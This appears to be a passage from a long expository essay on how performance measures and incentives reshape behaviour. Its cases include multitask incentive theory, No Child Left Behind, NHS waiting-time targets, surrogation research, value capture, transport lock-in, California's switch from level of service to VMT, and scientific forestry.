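where C is what her total hours cost her in effort and r is how much she dislikes risk. An extra tested hour earns her α, an extra untested hour earns her nothing, and both tire her equally. However small the bonus, she does best by putting every hour into tested skills. The theorem on omitted values has the same all-or-nothing outcome, but there the optimiser itself moved the resources. Here the school may care a great deal about untested skills and lose them through the way it pays her.

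A teacher on a fixed salary has no financial reason to prefer one task over the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so she will still put in some hours and divide them as the school asks.

Suppose the teacher has 10 hours, and the educational result is the square root of the product of tested and untested hours. The last column covers a different kind of teacher, who values the result for its own sake as well as the money. It shows the bonus per tested hour that would lead her to choose each split, as a multiple of what one point of the result is worth to her.

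| Tested hours | Untested hours | Result | Bonus that leads a caring teacher to this split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | none |
| 6 | 4 | 4.9 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | no bonus is large enough |

A teacher who cares only about money will choose the bottom row however small the bonus. The school would do better to pay her a flat salary, even if she then worked only four hours, because two hours on each task gives a result of 2.

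With the caring teacher, a small bonus does little damage and may be worth having if it makes her work longer. Suppose a bonus of 0.20 brings in one extra hour. She divides the 11 hours in the same proportion, 6.6 to 4.4, and the result rises to about 5.4. With a bonus of 1.33, she would have to work nearly 17 hours just to bring the result back to 5, so the best incentive in this case is weak but not zero.

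Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a more general rule. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the employer of one more hour on the tested and untested tasks, and let k be the number of untested hours the teacher gives up for each extra tested hour. The best bonus is then proportional to

B₁ − kB₂.

If k is 1 and both kinds of teaching are equally valuable, the best bonus is zero, even if the test is perfectly accurate. If the tasks help each other, as might happen if children who read better also got through their science lessons more quickly, k is negative and the bonus should be larger than it would be for the tested task alone. The argument over paying for test scores is therefore largely about the value of k, which researchers can study.

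Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a flat payment can be the best way to pay a building contractor, even one who doesn't mind risk. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether he is courteous and careful. If a careless job is worthless, a bonus for punctuality is a mistake. They suggest this is why contracts for home remodelling seldom include one, while contracts for commercial buildings, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, often do.

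Evidence from companies fits the theory. American fast-food chains let franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, but typically gave the managers of very similar company-owned restaurants no explicit incentive on sales or profit. A franchisee who let the restaurant deteriorate to raise this month's sales would damage her own property, whereas a manager would damage the company's. This pattern could have other explanations, and it does not show how public servants behave when a government starts to measure part of their work.

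### American schools under No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in January 2002, required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8 and to rate each school on its progress. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils and repeatedly missed their progress targets faced increasingly severe sanctions, from having to let pupils transfer to having to replace staff.

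The Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) reports a nationally representative survey of 349 school districts. Since the law took effect, 44% of districts had increased elementary school time for English or mathematics while cutting time for other subjects or breaks. These districts cut an average of 145 minutes a week, about a third of the time those subjects and breaks had before. The last column of the table averages the cuts over all districts, including those that made none.

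| Subject or period | Districts that cut it | Average weekly cut in those districts | Average over all districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social studies | 36% | 76 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Science | 28% | 75 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Art and music | 16% | 57 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Recess | 20% | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Physical education | 9% | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |

The survey asked officials to look back over five years and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the change the law caused. *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices* (Dee, Jacob and Schwartz, 2013) addressed both problems. It used surveys from 1994 to 2008 in which teachers reported how many hours a week they currently spent on each subject. About 30 states had introduced similar systems of tests and sanctions before 2002, so the federal law changed less there. The researchers used those states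 for comparison and estimated how far each group of states departed from its own earlier trend.

One study found that the law raised the share of core teaching time spent on English and mathematics by 3.6 percentage points, from about 74%. The share for science fell by 1.7 points and the share for social studies by 1.9, roughly a seventh of what each had before. The total time for the four subjects did not detectably change.

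Dee and colleagues describe these shifts as "fairly modest" and the Center on Education Policy calls its own "relatively large", but the two sets of figures are close. A typical teacher spent about 22 hours a week on the four core subjects, so a loss of 3.6 percentage points is about 47 minutes a week. In the district survey, science and social studies together lost 48 minutes when averaged over all districts. The match is partly luck, since one figure is a change over time and the other is an estimated effect of the law. Still, it suggests that the larger numbers come from describing only the districts that made cuts, although children in those districts did lose the full amount.

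Losses in arts teaching are harder to establish. In a Government Accountability Office study that Dee and colleagues cite, 90% of elementary teachers reported no change in time for the arts between the 2004–05 and 2006–07 school years. Any cuts schools made in the law's first two years would not show up in that comparison. Teachers in schools identified under the law as needing improvement were more likely than others to report a decline.

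Judson (2013), in *The relationship between time allocated for science in elementary schools and state accountability policies*, found evidence that schools give more time to what they are judged on. In states that included fourth-grade science results in their accountability formulas, significantly more teachers spent at least four hours a week on science. Time for reading and mathematics was about the same in all the states, so the extra science must have come from a longer day or from time spent on something else. States that chose to count science may also have already cared more about it.

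### What the pupils gained

Fourth-graders, who are nine or ten years old, became better at mathematics. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) used the same comparison between states and a national test that had no consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. Teachers had no reason to prepare anyone for this test, so it is an independent measure that can detect corrupted scores. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 7.2 points, or 0.23 standard deviations, which is about a quarter of the gap between Black and white pupils in 2000. The share of children who reached the test's basic level rose by 10 percentage points, from 64%.

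The effects were larger for Hispanic children and for children poor enough to receive free lunches. Dee and Jacob also looked for damage to stronger pupils and found none, which is reassuring because the rules rewarded schools for getting pupils over a pass mark. They cite research in Chicago by Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach in which pupils near that mark improved while those at the bottom did no better or got worse. Scores can also mislead. After an earlier accountability policy in Chicago, younger pupils did better on the test used to judge schools without making similar gains on a test that didn't count.

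Dee and Jacob found no consistent improvement in reading, although most of the extra teaching time had gone to English. Mathematics scores did improve, but the estimated increase in teaching time for mathematics was small and could have been due to chance. The reading estimates are less reliable, because reading scores before 2002 moved too erratically to give a good trend. Still, they give little support to the defence that children lost some science and history in order to read better.

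Higher spending may also explain part of the mathematics gain. In the states where accountability was new, the law led districts to spend about $570 more per pupil each year, mostly from state and local revenue, and teachers' pay rose. This makes it hard to separate the effect of measuring schools from the effect of spending more on them.

The losses look less serious in *Under Pressure* (Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz, 2014), which compared very similar schools that faced different risks of failing because their states applied the law differently. Teachers under more pressure felt less secure in their jobs, but the effects on children's enjoyment of learning and on their achievement in reading, mathematics and science were neutral or positive. Pupils showed no sign of knowing less science, even though it had lost teaching time. Perhaps children who read and calculate better learn science faster,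 which would make the tasks partly complementary, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of a negative k.

No comparable results exist here for history, music or play. The law crowded out teaching time by about a seventh in the core subjects. That is much closer to how a caring teacher would respond to a moderate bonus than to how a teacher who cares only about the money would. Whether it was a bad trade depends on the value of the untested lessons.

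### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2000 the government set the National Health Service in England a series of waiting-time targets, with strong sanctions for the managers of hospitals that missed them. Critics called the regime "targets and terror". According to *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from the Office of Health Economics, the longest permitted wait for planned hospital treatment fell from 18 months in 2000 to 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008.

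*Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares England with Scotland, which has the same kind of health service but did not adopt England's targets regime. The proportion of patients waiting more than 6, 9 and 12 months fell in England relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the difference depended on which data were used.

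The government had targeted long waits, so this result alone cannot show whether hospitals neglected something else. *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, by the same researchers (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010), found no sign that English hospitals had met their targets by diverting effort from less closely monitored care. It also suggests that targets may work where people largely agree that performance has to improve.

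A national average can hide serious harm at a single hospital. In 2003 a House of Commons committee heard that Bristol Eye Hospital had met its target for new patients by cancelling and postponing follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Some existing patients lost sight while they waited. This is an example of the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, because doctors had to divide their hours between new and existing patients.

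The best evidence concerns emergency departments. *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a rule that took effect in 2004. Hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered the target to 95%. Managers could lose their jobs if their hospitals did badly.

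A deadline like this gives staff a reason to act to meet the time limit. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) studied its effects with a method called bunching. They looked for an unusual number of patients whose time in the department ended just inside the limit, and estimated what the pattern would have been without the target. For the patients it affected, the target cut time in the department by 21 minutes and mortality by 14%. Doctors also treated these patients more intensively and admitted more of them to a ward, which is one way to meet the target.

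*The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, attributes the lives saved to shorter waits rather than to the extra admissions. If the admissions had saved them, doctors would have improved care by accident while trying to meet a deadline. The paper compares patients with different diagnoses, and periods when the wards had more or less room. Deaths fell most where waits fell most, and showed no relationship with admissions.

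A separate study of more than five million patients in England between 2016 and 2018 supports the same conclusion. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED* reports one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours from arrival to be admitted. The sickest patients might have waited longest for other reasons, so this is weaker evidence than the study of the target itself.

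The four-hour rule therefore distorted decisions and saved lives at the same time. The cluster of patients leaving just before the deadline is good evidence that people worked to the target, but judging the rule by that evidence alone would lead to the wrong conclusion about whether it helped. Getting patients out of a crowded department quickly was close to what they needed. Raising test scores may not be as close to giving students a good education.

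### When the measure changes what people want

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a teacher responds to a bonus, but her tastes stay the same. If the school abolished the bonus, she would divide her hours as she did before. Some evidence suggests that real people don't always return to their old behaviour when a bonus ends.

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who came more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Lateness at the six centres rose and settled at almost double its earlier level. After the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, parents kept coming late just as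 often.

One explanation is that parents had felt obliged not to impose on the teachers, and the fine turned the teachers' time into something they could buy. Psychologists call the wish to do something for its own sake *intrinsic motivation*. If a reward or penalty weakens it, people are less motivated after the reward or penalty is removed than they were before it was introduced. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents may have feared the centre would react harshly to repeated lateness, perhaps by refusing the child. In that case, the small fine showed them that the consequences were mild, and they still knew this after it was abolished. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. It involved ten centres, and a much larger fine might have worked.

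Accounting researchers have tested more directly whether a measure can replace the goal in someone's mind, which they call *surrogation*. For example, a manager whose job is to satisfy customers may start to treat the customer survey score as if it were satisfaction itself. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler introduced the term in *Lost in Translation* (2012), which studied people acting as managers who had both a strategy and a measure of it. Participants tended to choose whatever raised the measure, even where that worked against the strategy, and paying them according to the measure made this worse.

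The tendency to chase the measure persisted when the researchers removed the payment, and also when they changed it so that chasing the measure cost participants money, so pay alone does not explain it. Participants whose pay depended on several measures of the same strategy were less prone to it. In a further study, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers who had helped to select the strategy were also less prone to it, while taking part in discussions without a say in the choice did not seem to help.

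Later experiments looked at what causes this confusion. Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found that people who distorted their decisions to earn a bonus came to believe more strongly that the measure drove the outcome, possibly because this belief made their conduct feel consistent. Black, Meservy and colleagues (2021) found that showing managers a measure can be enough, even without money attached. In all these experiments, people ran imaginary businesses for a short time. The results show that the confusion happens easily, but not how long it lasts in someone who has taught or nursed for twenty years.

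It is also easy to mistake pressure to meet a target for surrogation. Harris and Tayler (2019) apply the idea of surrogation to the American bank Wells Fargo, which aimed to build long-term relationships with customers and measured its progress by the number of products each customer held. Staff opened accounts that customers had never asked for. The executives may well have confused the number of products with the relationships, but employees who invented accounts presumably knew that those accounts did not reflect any relationship with the customer.

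### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a broader version of this change in *Value Capture* (2024). A person starts with values that are rich and subtle, or still taking shape. She enters a social setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate her reasoning. For example, someone buys a step counter to be healthy and ends up caring about steps, or a scholar goes into philosophy out of curiosity and ends up aiming for publications in highly ranked journals.

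Nguyen also discusses the effect of published rankings on American law schools, using research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the rankings, schools pursued different missions, and applicants had to ask themselves what sort of legal education they wanted. Once a single ranking existed, many applicants took it for granted that they should attend the highest-ranked school that would admit them, so they no longer had to work out what they cared about.

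Nguyen's main objection is that people cannot adjust standardised metrics to fit their own lives, rather than that the numbers are inaccurate. People normally adjust their values as they find out what suits them. Large institutions, however, need measures that mean the same thing to everyone who uses them, so they have to strip out whatever depends on local circumstances or particular people. Someone who adopts such a measure as her own value cannot adapt it to her life without losing the comparability that made it attractive.

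People who adopt a metric as their own measure of success lose their reason to object to it, unlike people who only respond to its incentives. A teacher who drills her pupils because she fears for her job still thinks that art matters, and she may vote, complain or resign over it. If she has come to believe that good teaching means high scores, she has nothing to complain about. Values that the metric omits then lose their defenders as well as the time spent on them, and a survey of how satisfied staff are with the target would show an improvement.

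In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scoring systems give so much pleasure in games but so often take the pleasure out of work and study. A player takes up a goal, such as reaching the top of a climbing wall, because she enjoys trying to achieve it, and she can drop it when the game ends. If the game is dull, she can play another. An employee or student can rarely choose how she is scored, and the score still affects her outside work or school.

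Nguyen describes something many people recognise and supports his account with cases, but he does not estimate how common it is. The surrogation experiments make the mechanism credible. No Child Left Behind allows a rough test on a larger scale, because national surveys asked school principals to rank their goals before and after the law. The goals included basic skills and academic excellence, along with aims such as personal growth and good human relations. Dee and colleagues found that the law had no detectable effect on the share of principals who ranked basic skills or academic excellence first. But that share was already about 87%, so it had little room to rise. A principal can also keep the same ranking while thinking much less about the lower-ranked goals.

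### Critical users and shared numbers

Many people use metrics while keeping their own goals. A runner who wants to finish a marathon may follow a training plan to the kilometre for three months and then stop. A doctor can treat a blood-pressure reading as one sign among several. Nguyen accepts that people sometimes simplify their goals deliberately and for good reasons. He objects when people never made that choice or can no longer reconsider it. Observers can find it difficult to tell these cases apart, so critics of metrics may be tempted to regard anyone who likes a target as its victim.

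Some teachers evidently welcomed school accountability, though they also saw drawbacks. In a survey by the research organisation RAND in California, Pennsylvania and Georgia, which Dee and colleagues summarise, teachers reported that accountability had led them to look for more effective methods and that the general focus on pupils' learning had changed for the better. They also reported a narrower curriculum and more test preparation, particularly for children close to the pass mark.

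Managers may even want some surrogation. Jeff Reinking, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton studied 27 executives and middle managers and found that senior executives deliberately designed dashboards so that the people below them would treat the measures as the strategy. Operational managers believed that dashboards in line with the strategy improved their own performance and the organisation's. The evidence for this benefit is the managers' own perceptions, and the benefit depends on the executives having picked good measures. Still, supervisors would get little done if they had to rethink the company's purpose before every task.

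Shared numbers also let people hold someone responsible for work they cannot observe. Dee and Jacob make this argument about schools. Parents and voters cannot practically monitor what happens in classrooms, and supporters of accountability believed that too many schools, especially those teaching the children most at risk, had lost sight of their main job. The federal law also made states report results separately for groups of pupils, so a school could not hide one group's poor results behind a good average. Campaigners for those children could then cite the results in an argument with a school board, even if nobody had adopted them as a personal ideal.

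A common target can get hospital departments to work together when they would otherwise protect their own beds and staff. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that the emergency consultants Adrian Boyle and Ian Higginson defended the four-hour rule on these grounds when others proposed scrapping it. They called it a simple, well understood measure that drives the flow of patients through the whole urgent care system. They said that before the rule, departments were often full, waits were long and care was poor. An emergency doctor cannot empty a crowded department alone, because patients who need a bed have to wait until a ward discharges someone, and the target made that delay a problem for the hospital's managers too.

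When people use a metric to coordinate their work, each of them has less freedom to act on doubts about it. A ward sister may think that the four-hour target is arbitrary and that a particular patient would be better off staying a little longer where he is. But if she and her colleagues act on such views whenever they seem right, the emergency department fills up again. The target works only if most staff follow it most of the time, including when they would have judged differently.

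## How an optimised system reshapes its surroundings and becomes hard to reverse

Hospital staff know about the four-hour target and can decide how to respond to it, but targets also affect people who have never heard of them. A family that buys a house near a railway station seldom knows which formula planners used to choose its location. Once enough families have moved there, the next survey will show many passengers using the station, and the decision to build it will look right.

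### How a network creates its own demand

Suppose a town can afford one fast bus line, and two outlying districts want it. The north has 5,200 commuters and the south has 4,800, so the council, which wants the most riders, builds in the north. Over the next twenty years, developers put up flats near the northern stops and a few employers follow. As a result, 2,000 commuters who would have lived in the south live in the north instead. When the council surveys commuters again, it finds 7,200 in the north and 2,800 in the south, which gives it a strong case for a second northern line.

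If the council had started in the south and the same number of people had moved, the survey would have shown 6,800 in the south and 3,200 in the north, and would have supported a second southern line almost as strongly. The surveys are accurate in both cases, but they are poor evidence about the first decision because that decision helped to produce the numbers.

A model that holds demand fixed, as the Chattanooga one did, would always compare 5,200 commuters with 4,800. Planners also have land-use transport interaction (LUTI) models, which date from the 1970s and let homes and jobs move after a new link opens. But Raimbault and Le Néchet (2021), in *Introducing endogenous transport provision in a LUTI model*, point out that these models mostly treat the transport network as fixed. They would show people moving north, but not the council building a second line in response.

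The standard economic model of a city misses the loop for another reason. In the Alonso–Muth–Mills model, households weigh cheaper land against a longer commute to a single centre, and the city settles into a pattern in which no household wants to move. *Mathematical modeling of urban sprawl* (Barthelemy and Marquis, 2026) points out that adding one resident to this model in effect demolishes every building and rebuilds the city in the best new arrangement. The route of the first bus line would hardly matter in such a city. It matters in a real one because buildings stand for generations, and the reasons for running transport to them last as long.

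Raimbault and Le Néchet built a deliberately simple model of both halves of the loop, with two cities, one twice the size of the other. In each round, some residents and jobs move, and either a regional authority or one of the cities builds a road where it will most improve access for its own people. When the cities were far apart and homes and jobs stayed put, local decisions gave the largest total gain in access, but regional decisions gave the largest gain when homes and jobs could move. A planner who assumed that homes and jobs stay put would therefore have recommended the wrong level of government.

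That reversal comes from ten runs per setting with one choice of parameters, so it is evidence that a reversal can happen but little evidence of how often. The researchers also applied their model to China's Pearl River Delta, but they had to hold land use fixed there because of the available data, so that application cannot test the reversal.

### London's railways and London's suburbs

*The angiogenic growth of cities* (Capel-Timms, Levinson and colleagues, 2024) provides the fullest comparison with a real city. It reconstructs London's population and railways from 1831 to 2011. Before the first passenger trains in 1836, most Londoners had to live close to their work. The City of London began losing residents to the suburbs around 1851. By 1891, a fairly dense rail network covered the capital and suburban living was spreading.

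The model divides London into squares one kilometre across. From the late nineteenth century onwards, new residents favour squares where they would have the most income left after paying for housing and travel, and travel costs less near a well-connected station. New stations appear partly at random, but they are more likely where many people live nearby and where a railway line already runs. The residents a station attracts therefore make further stations nearby more likely.

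When the researchers gave the model the real railway, it reproduced the broad spread of London's population well, though it placed too many people near the centre in 1891, 1951 and 1991. When they gave it the real population, it produced 17% too many stations, and their locations were only partly right. When both could change, the simulated city had roughly the right shape and its railways branched roughly as the real ones did, but its stations were too concentrated around the centre. For Sydney, the researchers tested only how population responded to the real network.

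This is a respectable fit for such a simple model, but some of it comes from hindsight, because the researchers divided London's history into phases of growth, decline and regeneration and changed the equations to suit each one. A good fit also doesn't show that different early lines would have produced a different London. The half of the loop in which people follow transport has some separate support. *Modeling the spatial growth of cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2025) cites research on Switzerland in which accessibility was a stronger determinant of sprawl than population growth.

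An early plan for France's railways may have had lasting effects. In 1842 the national government planned railway lines radiating from Paris, although the older postal roads had not been centralised in that way. Raimbault and Le Néchet credit the plan with securing the capital's dominance. Paris was already the seat of government, so nobody can say how much of its later growth came from the plan.

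### Increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out how a series of sensible choices can end in *lock-in*, where an early choice has become so hard to reverse that people no longer take better alternatives. The key assumption in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) is that a technology benefits each user more as more people adopt it, perhaps because users learn how to improve it. Some technologies don't work this way, such as hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites. But when the benefits do increase with adoption, a small early lead can grow.

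In Arthur's simplest case, adopters with identical tastes arrive one at a time. Each chooses whichever option offers the greater benefit at that moment and keeps it. In an invented example, option A offers a benefit of 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter of A, and option B offers 8 plus 3 for each earlier adopter of B.

| Adopter | A, if everyone before chose A | B, if everyone before chose A | B, if everyone before had chosen B |
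|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 2nd | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| 3rd | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| 11th | 20 | 8 | 38 |

Suppose option A is worth 10 to its first adopter and 1 more to each adopter after that, while option B starts at 8 and rises by 3. The first adopter picks A because 10 is more than 8. The second compares 11 with 8 and also picks A. B stays at 8 because nobody has adopted it, so every later adopter picks A too. After ten adoptions, A is worth 20 to the next adopter. B would have been worth 38 if those ten had chosen it, but anyone who switches now gets only 8. The ten adopters receive 145 in total and would have received 215 from B, even though each chose the better option available at the time.

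A subsidy of slightly more than 2 to the first adopter would have changed the outcome. That person would have chosen B, and the second would have followed without a subsidy, because B would then have been worth 11 and A only 10. After ten adoptions of A, the next person needs a subsidy of more than 12 to choose B, and the three after that need more than 9, 6 and 3. The government must therefore spend over 30 before B can compete unaided. This is why Arthur doubted that modest taxes or subsidies could undo a lock-in.

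If all adopters were identical, an observer who knew the payoffs could predict the winner. Arthur's main model instead has two kinds of people, one naturally drawn to A and the other to B, who arrive in random order. Suppose the natural preference is worth 5 and each earlier adopter adds 1 to an option's payoff. Once A is six adopters ahead, even people drawn to B choose A, and B never gains another user. Which option reaches that point depends on who arrives early. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that people's expectations about what others will choose can make this lock-in worse.

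### How common is harmful lock-in?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that harmful lock-in is much rarer than this theory suggests. In "The Fable of the Keys" (1990), they examined its most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, which had supposedly kept out a faster layout designed by August Dvorak. They found that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was thin and came partly from Dvorak himself, and that a 1956 test for the US government gave no reason to retrain typists.

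They argued in 1995 that an outcome can depend on history, and people can later regret it, without anyone having made an avoidable mistake. A FindLaw article on path dependence sets a similar test, under which lock-in is harmful only if a better alternative exists, people know about it and switching to it would not cost much.

The worked example passes this test less easily than it seems to. It assumes that B improves by 3 with each adopter, but the first adopter could not have known that. Switching late may not be worthwhile either. If ten people have already chosen A, the next 13 will receive the same total whether they all choose A or all choose B, and if fewer than 13 are still to come, they will receive more by staying with A. If a company owned B, it could accept a loss of 2 on its first customer and recover the money from later ones. Arthur ruled this out by assuming that both technologies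 are open to everyone and that nobody can set their prices.

That last reply has less force for cities, because nobody owns the future of the invented town's southern half and can borrow against it. Governments also impose their standards by law, so an individual adopter can't always choose the alternative. The rest of the objection still applies. Anyone who claims that a region is locked into the wrong transport system has to show that another would have served it better, and that the gain would cover the cost of changing.

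### Grading roads by drivers' delay

American traffic engineers grade roads from A, for free-flowing traffic, down to F, on a scale called *level of service*. The scale became standard in the profession soon after it appeared in the 1965 *Highway Capacity Manual*, according to *SB 743 Implementation by Local Governments for Land Use Projects* (Volker, Hosseinzade and Handy, 2023). At a junction, engineers usually calculate the grade from average delay or the ratio of traffic to capacity.

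The grade is only a rough proxy for how drivers feel about a road. Matute and Pincetl (2019), in *Use of Performance Measures that Prioritize Automobiles over Other Modes*, cite a test in which the manual's 2010 method gave the correct grade in 77% of cases. They also cite a study suggesting that drivers at traffic lights notice at most three or four levels of quality. Engineers also often measure only the busiest fifteen minutes of the day, so a road that jams briefly at the end of the school day can get the same grade as one that is jammed for seven hours.

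In California the grade gradually acquired legal force. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), passed in 1970, requires public bodies to study the environmental harm a project may do before approving it, and to reduce significant harm where feasible. San Francisco and many other places adopted level of service in the 1970s in response to state guidelines, although the Act did not call for it. In many cities, traffic engineers adopted it without consulting the public or the council. In 1990 the legislature made level-of-service standards on main roads a condition for receiving petrol-tax money. By the late 1990s the grade was an explicit part of environmental review, so a measure devised to describe roads could delay the building of flats.

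Level of service counts vehicles and ignores how many people are in them. Suppose a new bus lane saves two minutes for a bus with 50 passengers and delays 40 solo drivers by 30 seconds each. The passengers save 100 minutes in total and the drivers lose 20, a net saving of 80 minutes. But level of service counts the bus as one vehicle, so the 2 minutes it saves are outweighed by the 20 the cars lose, and the street's grade gets worse. Bicycle lanes, wider pavements and raised crossings can have the same effect. Streetsblog USA's *The End for LOS in California* (2014) reports that a lawsuit held up San Francisco's bicycle plan for years, and that CEQA required cities to make up for delays to cars even when a project helped everyone else on the street.

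A project that fails the test has to restore the grade. Matute and Pincetl list the usual remedies, including extra lanes, turning lanes and less pedestrian traffic across the junction. Pedestrians then walk further to a crossing, wait longer and cross a wider road. If an area has no room for more lanes, the city often asks the developer to build less, or rejects the project.

The rule most hindered building in places where people would have driven least. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Evolving Use of Level of Service Metrics in Transportation Analysis* explains that reviewers flagged *infill* projects, which use vacant land inside an existing city, because they added traffic, though relatively little, to junctions that were already congested. Projects on the outskirts went ahead despite adding far more driving, because it was spread over emptier roads.

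Congestion normally discourages driving, because some people respond by sharing a car, travelling at another time or taking the train. But a city that has to meet a target for delay responds to congestion by widening roads or building less densely, and both encourage people to drive more. The new traffic eventually increases delays again. Caltrans, California's transport department, says that the effort to eliminate delay led to more road capacity and more driving.

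The size of this effect is uncertain. Matute and Pincetl rate the influence of car-centred measures on California's petrol use as high, but rate their own certainty as medium. Smoother traffic burns less fuel per mile, which offsets some of the fuel used in driving the extra distance. The amount of extra driving a wider road brings depends on how many trips people had been avoiding because of traffic, and those are hard to count because they never took place.

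### California changes the measure

By 2013 the state had committed to cutting its greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2020, but its environmental law was encouraging wider roads. Senate Bill 743, signed that year, ordered state officials to replace level of service in environmental review. They chose *vehicle miles travelled* (VMT), the amount of driving a project generates, and issued the rules in 2018. Cities and counties had to switch by July 2020. Pasadena had already switched in 2014. San Francisco switched in March 2016, according to the city's *Background on CEQA Transportation Analysis*.

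The new measure can reverse whether a project passes review. Suppose the average resident of a region drives 20 miles a day. Most cities that set a specific limit for housing put it about 15% below the existing average, so the limit here would be 17 miles. Flats near the centre whose residents would drive 12 miles a day pass, however crowded the nearest junction is, while houses on the edge whose residents would drive 30 miles fail, even if the roads around them are empty. Reviewers had previously presumed that bus and bicycle projects harmed traffic. The state proposed presuming instead that these projects reduce driving, unless someone shows otherwise.

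Volker and colleagues tried to find out how all 539 of California's cities and counties had responded, and obtained information on 274. All 274 accepted that they had to switch. About 81% had adopted limits on VMT, were working on them or were informally using another authority's, and 66% had limits specific enough to summarise. The experts they interviewed agreed that the change could speed up building in urban areas, but not in suburbs or the countryside.

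Local governments are doing little to find out whether Californians drive less as a result. Only 38% mentioned a requirement to monitor the steps developers take to reduce driving, and just 18 authorities gave any real direction on how to do it. The researchers thought local governments were unlikely to monitor rigorously unless the state or a regional body helped.

Before the law changed, officials often had estimates of how much driving a project would cause, but these made little difference while approval depended on another figure. Volker and colleagues read 249 environmental impact reports from 2001 to 2016 for projects in Los Angeles, Sacramento and San Joaquin County. Of these, 160 estimated the driving, but only one treated it as an impact in its own right. The other 159 used the estimate to calculate things like air pollution.

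Level of service has also survived outside environmental review. *Using Vehicle Miles Traveled Instead of Level of Service* (Volker, Hosseinzade and Handy, 2024) reports that all 171 authorities whose practice could be established still used level of service for planning or for judging projects, though often in a less thorough and less expensive form. This is understandable, since delay is a real problem and VMT does not measure it. VMT is also narrow in another way, as the Department of Transportation notes, because it does not show how well people can reach the places they need. A development whose residents seldom travelled would therefore score very well, even if they had trouble reaching those places.

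In June 2025 the state changed the law again, exempting infill housing in urban areas from CEQA review, according to CalChamber's *CEQA Relief for Housing in Budget Trailer Bills* (2025). CEQA Developments' *State Budget Bill Includes Landmark CEQA and Housing Law Changes* (2025) reports that developers of projects that still need review can now make up for excess driving by paying into a state fund for development near public transport, if the approving authority consents. The law required initial guidance on the fee by July 2026 and final rules by January 2028. Beveridge & Diamond's *CEQA Reforms* adds that the legislature passed more changes to the Act later in 2025 and had further proposals for 2026.

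As of 2026, VMT is still the measure for transport impacts under CEQA, but most of the urban infill housing that SB 743 was partly meant to help is now exempt from CEQA review. This will make it harder to tell how much SB 743 achieved, since any rise in city building after 2025 could be due to the exemption.

California's experience is evidence against the strongest claims about lock-in. One measure had shaped planning for some forty years, yet the legislature removed it from environmental review with an ordinary law. The law applied to every city at once, so the legislature did not have to persuade them one by one. Matute and Pincetl expected a new measure to affect decisions immediately, but thought the full effects would take decades, because a city cannot easily undo the roads and suburbs it has already built.

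### Forests planted to fit a table

Forests are even slower to change than suburbs. The political scientist James C. Scott opened *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with the scientific forestry that developed in Prussia and Saxony from the late eighteenth century. Officials wanted a steady income from timber, so foresters drew up tables of how much wood a standard tree would yield at a given size and age. Over time they replaced mixed woodland with forests that suited the tables, clearing the undergrowth and planting Norway spruce or Scots pine of a single age in straight rows.

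The old woods had given villagers grazing, firewood, fodder and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the tables. The new forests gave villagers much less but were far easier to count, so the tables became more accurate as the forest came to resemble them, much as the survey in the invented town came to favour the north.

According to Scott, the first planted generation grew very well, partly because the old forest had built up the soil, and problems appeared in the second. He relied on the forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote in 1968 that pure spruce stands commonly lost 20 to 30% of their output over two or three generations. Uniform stands are also vulnerable to storms and insects. Since 2018, drought and bark beetles have killed spruce across large areas of Germany, often on sites warmer and drier than those where the tree grows naturally.

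Other evidence makes it doubtful that scientific forestry failed by its own standard. In 2014 Hans Pretzsch and colleagues published measurements from Central European trial plots, some of which foresters had tracked since the 1870s. Stands of spruce and beech were adding volume 10 to 30% faster than in 1960. The researchers attributed this mainly to warmer weather and longer growing seasons, so it does not show that planting a single species was sound, but such growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. Some of the earlier woods were also in poor health. Villagers had grazed animals in them and raked up fallen leaves for bedding, which impoverished the soil, and foresters chose conifers partly because they would grow on such land.

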